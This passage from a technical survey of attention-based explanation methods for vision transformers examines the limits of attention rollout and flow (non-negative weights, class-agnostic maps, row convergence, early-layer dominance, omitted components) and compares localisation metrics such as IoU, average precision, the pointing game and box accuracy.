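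Schlesinger and colleagues tested plain averaging by using it to discard patches at three points in DeiT-Small. They removed the patches with the lowest [CLS] attention, averaged over all heads and all layers up to that point, and then fine-tuned the model. ImageNet accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 79.8% for the model that kept every patch. A small trained network that chose the patches from attention data reached 79.2% with the same total computation. This network also received information about attention between patches, so the gain can't all be attributed to better weighting of the layers. The comparison also lacks a single-layer version, so it doesn't show whether the plain average was better than one layer. In a further test, a trained network that also used the token vectors still reached 79.5% with head-averaged attention, so averaging over heads need not be very harmful.

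### The first test of rollout and flow

The variance formula doesn't apply to rollout, because rollout multiplies the layers' matrices together. The matrices of all earlier layers spread a random error in a late [CLS] row over many tokens, but they also spread any signal in that row. Whether spreading the error is worth spreading the signal has to be tested by experiment, and Abnar and Zuidema ran the first test when they introduced rollout.

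The test used the same model as the earlier check of raw attention, which has 6 layers with 8 heads each and predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the word "key" correctly indicates a singular verb, while "cabinets" wrongly suggests a plural one. The model was right 96% of the time. Each method's scores were compared with the effects of blanking out words in 2,000 test sentences, again by rank correlation. Rollout and flow "at layer 4", for example, combine layers 1 to 4.

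| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, combining layers raised the correlation from 0.29 to about 0.7. Results also varied less between sentences, with the standard deviation falling from 0.39 for raw attention to 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow.

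However, raw attention from layer 1 alone reached 0.69, nearly matching the combination of all six layers, probably because no mixing between words has happened before layer 1. Choosing that layer with confidence required the blank-out scores, and the choice probably doesn't transfer to images, where the first layers tend to attend to edges or fixed regions. Abnar and Zuidema did not test a weighted sum. The best one would have scored at least 0.69, since it could give layer 1 all the weight, so the experiment is weak evidence that multiplying layers is better than adding them.

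At layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only in the weight of [CLS] on itself, yet it scores 0.32 while raw attention scores 0.69. Rollout presumably scores lower because it moves [CLS] up the ranking, which can lower a rank correlation a lot in a short sentence. Comparisons between raw attention and rollout in this table therefore partly reflect how each treats [CLS].

Rollout and flow had a smaller advantage over raw attention in a second test, which correlated each method's scores with the gradient of the output with respect to each input word. The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes. At the last layer, raw attention had a correlation of 0.46, rollout 0.54 and flow 0.61, while raw attention at layer 1 had 0.53. On DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT used here to judge sentiment, the advantage nearly vanished, with correlations of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for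 rollout and 0.14 for flow. The DistilBERT test used 100 sentences and the standard deviations were about 0.2, so each average has a standard error of about 0.02. The 0.04 gap between raw attention and rollout is weak evidence that rollout is better, and all three methods correlated poorly with the gradients.

Chefer and colleagues object that both measures come from the network the maps are meant to explain, and that the maps were compared only with raw attention. The second objection seems right. The first matters less if the goal is faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns what that network's output depends on. But agreement with blank-out scores doesn't show that a map separates the relevant from the irrelevant in a way a person would recognise. In one sentence that the model classified correctly, the subject was "article" and a later noun was "systems". Changing "article" to "articles"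 flipped the prediction, yet rollout and flow gave relatively high weight to both nouns.

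## Why can the combined map not mark off the object?

The map gives high weights to both "article" and "systems", although the two words are probably evidence for opposite answers, singular and plural. Attention weights are never negative, so any map built from attention alone can show that [CLS] drew on both words but not whether they pushed the prediction in different directions.

The same limit applies to images, and it is one of several that follow from the calculation itself.

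### Nothing can cancel

Consider what one head passes to [CLS]. Let $\alpha_j$ be the weight that [CLS] gives to token $j$, $u_j$ the vector that the head would add to [CLS] if all its weight were on that token, and $g_c$ the direction in which a small change to the [CLS] vector raises the score of class $c$ fastest. To a first approximation, token $j$ changes the class score by

$$\alpha_j\,(u_j \cdot g_c).$$

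The weight $\alpha_j$ is positive, but the product in brackets can have either sign. Suppose a dog patch and a cat patch each have a weight of 0.2, and their products for the class "dog" are +1 and −1. Together they contribute nothing to the score, but the attention map gives them a combined weight of 0.4. A single patch's contributions can also cancel if it supports the class in layer 5 and counts against it in layer 9. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout because it doesn't separate positive from negative contributions, so a token can get a high score when its contributions should have cancelled.

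*What Helps—and What Hurts* gives some evidence that the lost signs carry information. Its maps use much the same formula but keep the negative scores. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, asking about "tusker" gives positive scores on the elephant and negative ones on the zebra, and asking about "zebra" reverses them. On two datasets of everyday photographs, the negative scores matched the outlines of the other objects only roughly. The intersection over union (the area both regions cover, divided by the area either covers) was 0.26 on VOC 2012 and 0.11 on COCO. The signs describe the effect of very small changes, so they don't show what the model would predict if the zebra were absent.

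Non-negativity also explains the ceiling on weighted sums, which can't favour the object more than the best single layer does. Let $T_\ell$ be the total score that layer $\ell$ gives to all patches, $s_\ell$ the share of that total on the object, and $s_{\max}$ the largest such share in any layer. With non-negative weights $w_\ell$, the share in the combined map is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell w_\ell\, s_\ell\, T_\ell}{\sum_\ell w_\ell\, T_\ell} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_\ell w_\ell\, s_{\max}\, T_\ell}{\sum_\ell w_\ell\, T_\ell} \;=\; s_{\max}.$$

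The ceiling holds even if someone uses the object's outline to tune the weights for each image. Negative weights would remove it. Suppose one layer gives 0.6 to the object and 0.4 to the background, and another gives 0.2 and 0.8. Subtracting half of the second map from the first leaves 0.5 on the object and 0 on the background.

However, the order of the patches can improve while the share stays the same. Take two object patches, F₁ and F₂, and one background patch B:

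| Map | F₁ | F₂ | B | Share on the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer *a* | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Layer *b* | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 70% |

In each layer, one object patch scores below the background, but in the average both score above it. Marking every patch that scores above the averaged map's mean (0.33) therefore picks out exactly the object. So the ceiling matters more to someone who reads the heat map's brightness as an amount of evidence than to someone who only wants an outline.

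The ceiling doesn't apply to rollout, which averages the rows of all tokens, not just those of [CLS]. An object patch's row can have a larger share of its attention on the object than any [CLS] row, which is how rollout raised the ratio from 3:1 to about 3.7:1 in an earlier example. But rollout still can't cancel anything, because it only multiplies and adds non-negative numbers.

Isolated peaks in the combined map are hard to remove. Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, trace some of them to the softmax, which gives a query–key match score of 5 about 20 times the weight of a score of 2. They argue that patches in a uniform background match one another well because their pixels are similar, and that repeated softmax operations turn this into a bright spot. In their examples, the spot appears both in a plain sum over all layers and in rollout. They replace the softmax with a sigmoid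 when drawing the map, which gives the two scores nearly equal weights (0.99 and 0.88).

The example images are better evidence that the peaks exist than that the explanation for them is right. The network uses the softmax weights to combine its value vectors, so a sigmoid map understates weights that the model used. Whether a peak is an error depends on what the head passed on from that patch.

### One map for every class

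The network computes everything in the rollout formula before the classifier turns the final [CLS] vector into class scores, so replacing the classifier would not change the heat map. Chefer and colleagues leave rollout and raw attention out of their tests on the true class, as opposed to the predicted one, because each method would give the same map for both classes.

A picture of a dog and a cat therefore gets the same map for both labels, so the map can't mark off the right object for each. If a picture contains $k$ labelled objects that don't overlap, the shares of the map's weight on those objects add up to at most 100%. The share on the right object, averaged over the $k$ labels, is therefore at most $1/k$. For the dog and the cat, that is at most 50%, even if no weight falls on the grass.

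Outlines obey a similar limit. Let $M$ be the region that the map marks as foreground and $D_1, \ldots, D_k$ the objects. The union of $M$ with any object is at least as large as $M$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{|M\cap D_i|}{|M\cup D_i|}\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{|M\cap D_i|}{|M|}\;\le\;1.$$

The average intersection over union for the $k$ labels is again at most $1/k$. A map that perfectly outlines two animals of equal size scores 0.5 for each.

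How much this matters depends on the pictures. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) applies rollout to CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs with one labelled object each, and argues that a class-agnostic map still shows where the model attends there. Leem and Seo drop pictures with more than one class from their numerical comparison on VOC 2012, so rollout is not penalised there for being class-agnostic. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tests only whether the map highlights the pixels that led to the model's own prediction. A class-agnostic map can do well on that test if most of the information [CLS] collects supports the predicted class.

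Rollout's score drops more than that of class-specific maps on datasets where images often contain several objects. *What Helps—and What Hurts* measured rollout's intersection over union at 0.36 on ImageNet, 0.07 on VOC 2012 and 0.13 on COCO, while the paper's own class-specific maps scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.30. Rollout therefore kept about a fifth of its ImageNet score on VOC 2012, and the class-specific maps kept about two thirds. But the datasets probably also differ in object size, and the paper counts as foreground only what exceeds half of the rescaled range, which penalises maps with a few bright peaks. Class information alone is evidently not enough to mark off the object, since a class-specific method based on relevance propagation scored 0.12 on COCO, slightly below rollout.

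Class-agnosticism might also explain why the map highlights grass in a picture of a single dog. An ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 class scores from the same [CLS] vector, so [CLS] may collect information about grass because it helps to distinguish between other classes, such as golf balls and ping-pong balls. The grass would then appear in the map without affecting the score for "dog". The comparisons above don't test this possible mechanism.

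### The rows converge

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares explanation methods on vision transformers and convolutional networks, describes rollout as a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. The walk for the heat map starts at [CLS] after the last layer and moves down towards the input. At each layer it stays on its token with probability ½. Otherwise it moves to a token, possibly the same one, with the current token's attention weights as the probabilities. The [CLS] row of $R$ gives the probability that the walk ends at each token, and the row of a sky patch gives the probabilities for a walk that starts at that patch.

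After many steps, the position of a random walk tends to depend very little on where it started. If that happens here, the map for [CLS] becomes nearly the same as the map for any patch.

Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which compares the two most different rows of a matrix:

$$\kappa(R)=\frac12\max_{i,k}\sum_{j}\left|R_{ij}-R_{kj}\right|.$$

It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some two rows have no token in common. For the rows $(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$ and $(0.1,\,0.3,\,0.6)$ the differences are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so the coefficient is 0.4, which means that 40% of one row's weight has to move to turn it into the other.

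Their theorem compares every row with the average row, $v_j=\frac1n\sum_i R_{ij}$. For every token $i$,

$$\sum_j\left|R_{ij}-v_j\right|\;\le\;\frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,\kappa(R).$$

A row's difference from the average row is the average of its differences from all $n$ rows. The row's difference from itself is zero, and each of the other $n-1$ differences has a total size of at most $2\kappa(R)$. With a coefficient of 0.001, every row is therefore within 0.002 of the common profile $v$, and a heat map for a patch of sky would look just like the one for [CLS].

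When the coefficient is small, the last layer also has little effect on the final map. If the rollout of layers 1 to 11 has coefficient $\kappa$, replacing the last layer's [CLS] row with any other row moves at most $\kappa/2$ of the final map's weight. Even if [CLS] attended only to the dog in layer 12, the map would barely change.

Whether the coefficient gets small depends on the attention matrices. Biccari and colleagues derive the bound

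$$\kappa(R)\;\le\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1+\kappa(A_\ell)}{2}.$$

If every layer of a 12-layer model has $\kappa(A_\ell)=0.5$, the bound is 0.03. If every layer has 0.9, the bound is 0.54, which permits large differences between rows, so the bound alone doesn't prove that rows converge with depth. One layer can't do much more than halve the differences, because half of every row stays on its own token.

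In the models they trained, the rows converged quickly:

| Layers | Measured coefficient | $2^{-L}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The last column shows what the coefficient would be if all rows within each attention matrix were identical. The measured coefficients are within a factor of two of this value at every depth. The models explained 69–70% of the variance in the target at all depths, so the convergence doesn't reflect a change in accuracy.

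But these tabular models predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, each with its own token, and have no [CLS] token. Biccari and colleagues also averaged the rollout matrices over all people in the test set before computing the coefficient. Averaging can cancel out differences between rows that exist for each person, so the resulting coefficient can be lower than the average of the individual coefficients, but never higher. In an image, two distant patches may attend to entirely different neighbourhoods, which would keep $\kappa(A_\ell)$ close to 1. The coefficient of a 12-layer vision transformer could therefore be far larger than 0.00076.

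Rows can also converge without becoming uniform. The coefficient is 0 when all rows are uniform, but also when they all put their entire weight on the same token. *What Helps—and What Hurts* says that rollout often over-smooths, making tokens look uniformly important, but this requires the rows to be similar and their common profile to be flat. The profile was rather flat in the tabular models, where moving about 7% of its weight would have made it uniform, compared with about 1% in untrained models.

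If all patches draw mainly on the object, the common profile highlights the object and convergence does not harm the outline. But convergence does remove the differences between the [CLS] token's attention and that of the other tokens, which are usually the reason for looking at the [CLS] row.

Some of the convergence comes from the fixed factor ½. If attention instead has weight $\lambda$ in each layer, and all rows of each attention matrix are identical, the coefficient of the identity matrix in the combined map is $(1-\lambda)^L$. For 12 layers, this is 0.0002 with $\lambda=0.5$ but 0.28 with $\lambda=0.1$.

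*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) estimated such weights for ten language models from the sizes of the attention update and the token vectors before and after it. It then compared rollout's average profile over text positions with each position's influence, measured by gradients. The error was the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that the values in one profile would have to move to match the other. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error averaged 0.60 with the fixed ½ and 0.09 with the estimated weights.

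They also prove that, under certain boundedness conditions, the total amount of mixing over all layers, not depth alone, decides whether the rows collapse. In their models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so collapse means that all the weight ends up on the first token. A vision transformer has no such restriction, and the experiment concerns average positions, not the content of any one input. Still, the experiment shows that the ½ can badly distort rollout. A map with better weights might preserve more of what [CLS] attended to.

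### Early layers can dominate

The random walk goes from the output to the input, so its last steps are through the early layers. A special case shows how much this order can matter. The derivation is elementary and doesn't come from a published source.

Suppose that within each layer all tokens attend in the same way, so that every row of $A_\ell$ is the same row $v_\ell$. For two layers, rollout is $\tfrac14(I+A_1+A_2+A_2A_1)$. Each row of $A_2A_1$ is a weighted average of the rows of $A_1$. These are all $v_1$, so $A_2A_1=A_1$. Layer 1 then counts twice:

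$$R=\tfrac14 I+\tfrac12A_1+\tfrac14A_2 .$$

Adding a third layer works the same way. Multiplying from the left by $\tfrac12(I+A_3)$ halves the coefficient of $I$, leaves those of $A_1$ and $A_2$ unchanged, and adds $A_3$ with a coefficient of ⅛. For $L$ layers,

$$R=2^{-L}I+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}2^{-\ell}A_\ell ,$$

so, apart from the small identity term, every row of $R$ is

$$\tfrac12v_1+\tfrac14v_2+\tfrac18v_3+\cdots+2^{-L}v_L .$$

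In this case rollout is a weighted sum of maps, but with weights that few people would choose. The first three layers get 87.5% of the weight. In a 12-layer model, the last layer, whose map people usually draw, gets 1/4096 of the weight, and layer 1 gets 2,048 times as much.

In an invented example, the object covers 30% of the picture. Layers 1 to 3 put 30% of their attention on it, no better than chance, while layers 4 to 12 put 80% on it. The plain average puts 67.5% on the object, but rollout puts only 36% there. Im and colleagues blame noise in the early layers for rollout's poor maps in DeiT-Tiny. Starting the product at a later layer keeps the pattern of halving weights, so if it starts at layer 7, that layer gets half the weight.

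Real attention matrices don't have identical rows, but part of the result is true of any model. Multiplying out the factor for layer 1, then the one for layer 2 and so on gives

$$R=2^{-L}I+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}2^{-\ell}\,\hat A_L\cdots\hat A_{\ell+1}\,A_\ell ,$$

where the product before $A_\ell$ is the identity when $\ell=L$. In the random walk, half of the weight belongs to walks whose final jump uses layer 1's attention, a quarter to those that last jump in layer 2, and so on. So 87.5% of the weight always lands where some token attended in layers 1 to 3. The later layers can only influence *which* tokens' early attention counts.

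How much the later layers affect the half of the weight that passes through layer 1's attention depends on where patches attend in that layer. If object patches attend to nearby object patches in layer 1, and [CLS] attends mainly to object patches in later layers, rollout preserves that focus with only a little blurring. If all patches have the same attention pattern in layer 1, the later layers make no difference to that half. Vision transformers probably fall in between, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues found both short-range and long-range heads in the lower layers.

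In Abnar and Zuidema's small text model, only the first couple of layers showed clear differences between positions, and the [CLS] weights were almost uniform above layer 3. Because the late layers weight positions almost equally, rollout in this model should depend mostly on the early layers. This fits the earlier result that the full rollout and layer 1's raw attention predicted the blank-out effects about equally well, although similar correlations don't show that the two maps agree.

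*From Transformer to Biology* (2024) reports a different result for rollout on a two-layer transformer that plays Pac-Man. The product $A_2A_1$ had a much smaller norm than the single-layer terms, and dropping it hardly changed the scores, so rollout was nearly a sum of the two layers' maps. Since every row of a product of attention matrices still sums to 1, its [CLS] row can only have a small norm if it spreads its weight over many tokens. A nearly even spread adds about the same amount to each token, so it barely changes the pattern. The product has only a quarter of the weight in a two-layer model, but products of two or more attention matrices have over 99% in a 12-layer model, so they can't be dropped there.

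### What the attention matrices leave out

Attention weights are only one factor in what a token contributes. Each part of the network that rollout leaves out can mislead a reader of the map in a different way:

| Part left out | What it does | How the map can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value vectors and output projections | Determine what a head adds to a token for each unit of attention | A patch with a large weight may contribute almost nothing |
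| Normalisation | Rescales token vectors before each sublayer | Rollout's equal split between old and new content may be far off |
| Feed-forward sublayers | Rewrite each token's vector separately | Content that arrived through attention may disappear or grow |
| Differences between heads | Let heads pass on different kinds of content | The average counts a useless head as much as a decisive one |
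| Classifier | Turns the final [CLS] vector into class scores | Content that the classifier ignores still counts in full |

Value vectors matter most directly for the background. Suppose [CLS] gives a sky patch a weight of 0.5 and a bird patch 0.1, but the head passes on a vector 100 times larger for the bird. The sky patch is five times as bright in the map, yet the bird patch adds a vector 20 times as large to [CLS]. Some models may also store information about the whole picture in background patches, so the value vectors there would contain something other than sky.

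The omitted parts contain most of the network's weights. In each layer of ViT-Base, the query and key maps have about 1.2 million weights, the value and output maps another 1.2 million, and the feed-forward sublayer 4.7 million. Only the query and key maps, a sixth of these weights, compute the attention matrix directly. But this comparison overstates how much the combined map leaves out, because the omitted parts of layers 1 to 11 also shape the vectors from which later layers compute their attention.

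The last layer's value vectors, output projection and feed-forward sublayer can't affect any attention matrix, and neither can the classifier, because no attention is computed from their outputs. One could replace all of them so that the prediction depends only on the sky, or not on the picture at all, and rollout would give the same map. The map therefore can't by itself establish what a prediction depended on.

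However, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which studies models that reason in text about a picture, offers a reasonable defence of attention. It points out that the weight multiplies what a region passes on, so a region with a weight near zero can add almost nothing through that head, regardless of its value vector. Attention can therefore predict the effect of removing a region fairly well, even though it leaves out the values. The argument is stronger for small weights, because a large weight allows a large contribution but doesn't guarantee one.

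The same paper adds that changing a region changes its key, and therefore the attention weights themselves, including small ones. It can also change later queries. The softmax forces each row to sum to 1, so removing a patch of sky redistributes its weight among the other patches. Rollout misses these effects because it treats the matrices as fixed.

In the age-prediction models, Biccari and colleagues compared rollout with scores computed from gradients of the whole model. At each depth, the two methods shared on average 50–78% of their six top-ranked variables, but the rank correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero. The low correlation may be due to the omitted components or to the flat common profile, since small random differences between training runs can reorder variables with nearly equal scores. Rollout's rankings did vary more between training runs than the gradient-based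 ones. In a second, synthetic dataset with 18 variables, the two rankings agreed moderately at several depths.

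## How is the separation of object and background measured?

To test how well a map separates an object from its background, researchers need photographs in which someone has marked the object, and a score for how well the map matches the marked area. Researchers use several scores, and some rank the same two maps in opposite orders.

### Photographs with marked objects

ImageNet-Segmentation is a common test set for vision transformers, and Chefer and colleagues used it to compare rollout with their own method. It has 4,276 images from 445 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with masks that assign each pixel to the object or the background. If a method succeeds on 70% of these images, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. Some tests are much smaller. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of up to 4.4 points for one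 localisation score, as one would expect from 128 images.

Masks take a long time to draw, so many datasets only have boxes. A box always includes some background. If a round object just fits into a square box, 21% of the box is background, and a map that highlights only the corners of the box still counts as on the object.

Much of the work on these scores comes from weakly supervised localisation, which trains a network on class labels alone and then uses its heat map to find the object. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) compared such methods in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They used boxes for ImageNet, and masks for 5,794 bird photographs from CUB-200 and 5,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object from OpenImages.

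### Two maps of sixteen patches

An example image is divided into a 4 by 4 grid of patches. The object fills the four patches in the top left corner, and the other twelve are background.

- Map one gives 0.10 to each object patch and 0.05 to each background patch.
- Map two gives 0.12 to each object patch, 0.30 to the background patch in the bottom right corner, and 0.02 to each of the other eleven.

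Both maps sum to 1, so the mean score in each is 0.0625. The last column of the table shows the result one can get without knowing anything about the object's position.

| Measure | Map one | Map two | No information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel accuracy, threshold at the mean | 100% | 94% | 75% (call everything background) |
| Foreground IoU, threshold at the mean | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 (call everything background) |
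| Mean IoU, threshold at the mean | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.38 (call everything background) |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.25 (same score everywhere) |
| Pointing game | hit | miss | 25% chance (random patch) |
| Box IoU, threshold at 0.2 of the maximum, one box around everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 (box around the whole image) |
| Box IoU, best threshold, box around the largest region | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 (box around the whole image) |
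| Share of the total on the object | 40% | 48% | 25% (same score everywhere) |

Map one separates the object perfectly by most of these measures, although 60% of its total attention is on the background. Map two has its brightest patch on the background, but a larger share of its total attention is on the object than in map one.

### Pixel accuracy and intersection over union

Let $M$ be the region that the map marks as foreground, $D$ the object, $M^c$ and $D^c$ everything outside them, and $N$ the number of pixels. Pixel accuracy is the fraction of pixels with the right label:

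$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{|M\cap D|+|M^c\cap D^c|}{N}.$$

Chefer and colleagues mark every pixel that scores above the map's mean as object. In map two, this rule marks the four object patches and the bright background patch, so 15 of 16 patches get the right label.

Pixel accuracy can be misleadingly high because background pixels usually outnumber object pixels. Labeling every pixel as background gives 75% accuracy if the object covers 25% of the image, and 95% if it covers 5%.

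Intersection over union (IoU) leaves out the background pixels that the map labels correctly. Its mean over foreground and background brings them back as a separate term:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap D|}{|M\cup D|},\qquad \mathrm{mIoU}=\frac12\left(\frac{|M\cap D|}{|M\cup D|}+\frac{|M^c\cap D^c|}{|M^c\cup D^c|}\right).$$

For map two, the IoU is 4/5 for the foreground and 11/12 for the background, so the mean is 0.86. Labeling everything as background gives an IoU of 0 for the foreground but 0.75 for the background, so the mean is still 0.38. If the object covered 5% of the image, that mean would be nearly 0.48. The abbreviation mIoU can also be confusing, because Niu and colleagues use it for the IoU of boxes, averaged over images.

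Foreground IoU is very sensitive to object size. Suppose a map marks the whole object and 5% of the background. If the object covers 25% of the image, the IoU is 0.87. If it covers 5%, the IoU is 0.51, even though the map wrongly marks the same share of the background. Pixel accuracy barely changes, from 96% to 95%. A difference in IoU between two datasets may therefore only mean that one has smaller objects.

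All of these scores also depend on the threshold. For map two, the cutoff used in *What Helps—and What Hurts* would be 0.16, halfway between 0.02 and 0.30. Only the bright background patch exceeds it, so the foreground IoU falls from 0.80 to 0.

The mean is a less extreme cutoff, but it can also fail when there is a strong peak. Suppose we raise the bright patch of map two to 0.70, lower the object patches to 0.06 each, and divide the remaining 0.06 among the other eleven. The mean is still 0.0625, so the object patches now fall just below it. Pixel accuracy drops to 69%, which is worse than labeling everything background, even though the order of the patches hasn't changed.

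### Average precision

Average precision avoids choosing a threshold by trying all of them. At a threshold $\tau$, precision is the fraction of the marked region that belongs to the object, and recall is the fraction of the object that the map marks:

$$\mathrm{Prec}(\tau)=\frac{|M_\tau\cap D|}{|M_\tau|},\qquad \mathrm{Rec}(\tau)=\frac{|M_\tau\cap D|}{|D|}.$$

Choe and colleagues lower the threshold step by step and weight each precision by the recall gained at that step:

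$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_{l}\mathrm{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\bigl(\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_l)-\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\bigr).$$

For map two, the highest threshold marks only the bright background patch, which adds no recall. At the next threshold, all four object patches are marked together with a precision of 4/5, so the average precision is 0.80. This result requires the four object patches to have exactly equal scores. If the scores differed slightly, the patches would be marked one at a time, with precisions of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and the average precision would be 0.68. Published comparisons use enlarged maps, where exact ties are rare.

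Within one image, average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether the object is slightly brighter than the background or a hundred times brighter. Map one would still score 1.00 if its object patches had 0.0626 and its background patches just under 0.0625, although a person looking at the unscaled map would not see the object.

Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of all images in a class before computing precision and recall, and then average over classes. Large objects therefore count for more, and scores from different images have to be comparable. They rescale each map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. Pooling the two example maps after this rescaling gives 0.84, while averaging their separate results gives 0.90.

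The chance level of average precision depends on whether the object or the background counts as the positive class. When the object is the positive class, a map with the same score everywhere has an average precision equal to the object's share of the image. Izadi and colleagues also compute average precision for finding the background, by inverting both the map and the mask. For an object that covers a quarter of the image, the chance level of that score is 0.75, and map two gets 0.98. High background scores are therefore easy to get when objects are small, and "average precision" can mean different things in different papers.

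### The pointing game and the share of the total

The pointing game only checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. For $K$ images, with scores $m^{(k)}_j$ and object $D^{(k)}$ in image $k$, the score is the fraction of hits:

$$\mathrm{PG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\!\left[\arg\max_j m^{(k)}_j\in D^{(k)}\right].$$

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game to test whether a map can pick out one kind of object in a crowded scene. It needs no threshold and very little processing, and it doesn't penalise a map for highlighting only a dog's nose. However, it considers only the map's highest pixel. A map can therefore pass with its peak on the dog and the rest of its weight on grass, while one that otherwise covers the dog well can fail because its peak is on a single background patch.

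Large objects are also easy to hit by chance, so the same paper reports a separate score for difficult images. *There and Back Again* (2020), which reuses the test, defines these as images where the object class covers less than 25% of the image and at least one other class is present. A class-agnostic map should perform worst on these images.

Niu and colleagues give a formula that also requires the model to predict the right class, so the score would partly measure the classifier. But they don't seem to have used this formula to calculate their reported scores. Under the formula, leaving out the misclassified images should divide the score by the model's accuracy. For their own method, leaving them out only raised the score from 80.09% to 81.25%, which would imply an accuracy of nearly 99%, far above what ViT-Base reaches on ImageNet.

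The share of the total on the object uses all the scores and no threshold:

$$s=\frac{\sum_{j\in D}m_j}{\sum_j m_j}.$$

The ceiling on weighted sums applies to this quantity. It comes closest to measuring how much of the map's weight lies on background, but it penalises faint, even weight over a large area as much as a few bright mistakes. In map one, twelve faint background patches add up to 60% of the weight.

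The share of the map on the object also depends on how the map is rescaled. Subtracting the minimum from map one sets every background patch to 0 and raises the share on the object from 40% to 100%. Doing the same for map two raises its share from 48% to 59%, so map one now has the larger share. This rescaling doesn't change the results of average precision, the pointing game or thresholding at the mean.

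### Boxes and tuned thresholds

When a dataset has boxes but no masks, the usual test is to threshold the map, draw a box around what remains, and compute the IoU of this box with the human-drawn one. Niu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.2 and the smallest enclosing rectangle.

The result depends on several choices that have little to do with the map. If 0.2 means a fifth of the maximum, all 16 patches of map one pass the threshold, because its background scores are half of the maximum. The box then covers the whole image, and the IoU is 0.25. Subtracting the minimum first leaves only the object, and the IoU is 1. In map two, the object and the bright patch in the opposite corner remain under both versions. A single rectangle around both covers the whole image, while a rectangle around the largest connected region fits the object exactly.

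Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, the conference version of their study, use the largest connected region and count an image as a success if the IoU reaches some level $\delta$, usually 0.5. They report the best success rate over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta)=\max_\tau\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\!\left[\mathrm{IoU}\bigl(\mathrm{box}(m^{(k)},\tau),\,B^{(k)}\bigr)\ge\delta\right],$$

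where $B^{(k)}$ is the human-drawn box. The threshold is the same for all images but may differ between methods.

A success rate doesn't show how well the boxes fit. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that an IoU of 49.9% and one of 1% both count as failures. It also contrasts a reported success rate of 98.45% on CUB-200, which suggests that the problem is nearly solved, with an IoU of 73.12%. The journal version by Choe and colleagues averages over $\delta$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which helps somewhat. It also uses the region whose box fits best instead of the largest region, so a bright patch elsewhere, as in map two, doesn't lower the score.

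Tuning the threshold changed how Choe and colleagues saw the research that followed class activation mapping (CAM), a 2016 method that makes heat maps from the last layers of a convolutional network. Later papers had reported large gains over CAM, for example from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB-200, on a measure that requires both the class and the box to be right. When Choe and colleagues retested the methods with the same tuning data and the best threshold for each, CAM averaged 64.5 over the three datasets. The five later methods they tested on all three scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower.

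Thresholds don't explain all of the apparent progress, since some of it came from better classifiers and different tuning. But the example maps show how a fixed threshold can mislead. Two of the later methods spread their scores over more of the object than CAM did, which enlarges the box at a threshold of 0.2, but their best boxes were not much better than CAM's.

The same problem could affect comparisons of attention maps. Rollout, raw attention and gradient-based maps have differently shaped score distributions, so a single threshold rule such as the mean may suit one better than another. A gain in pixel accuracy is more convincing if average precision rises too. Tuning the threshold requires the object outlines for the test images. A person with a single unlabelled photograph doesn't have an outline, so the tuned score measures the map at its best rather than what that person will see.

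### Centred objects

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so Choe and colleagues include a baseline that doesn't use the image's content. It is a round blob that is brightest at the centre of the image and fades with distance from it.

| Dataset (measure) | Centre blob | CAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (box success rate) | 48.9 | 62.4 |
| CUB-200 (average precision) | 55.9 | 70.8 |
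| OpenImages (average precision) | 46.7 | 60.5 |

A trained network with a well-chosen setup beats the blob by only about 14 points. Some of the gradient-based explanation maps tested on OpenImages scored about 45, slightly below the blob.

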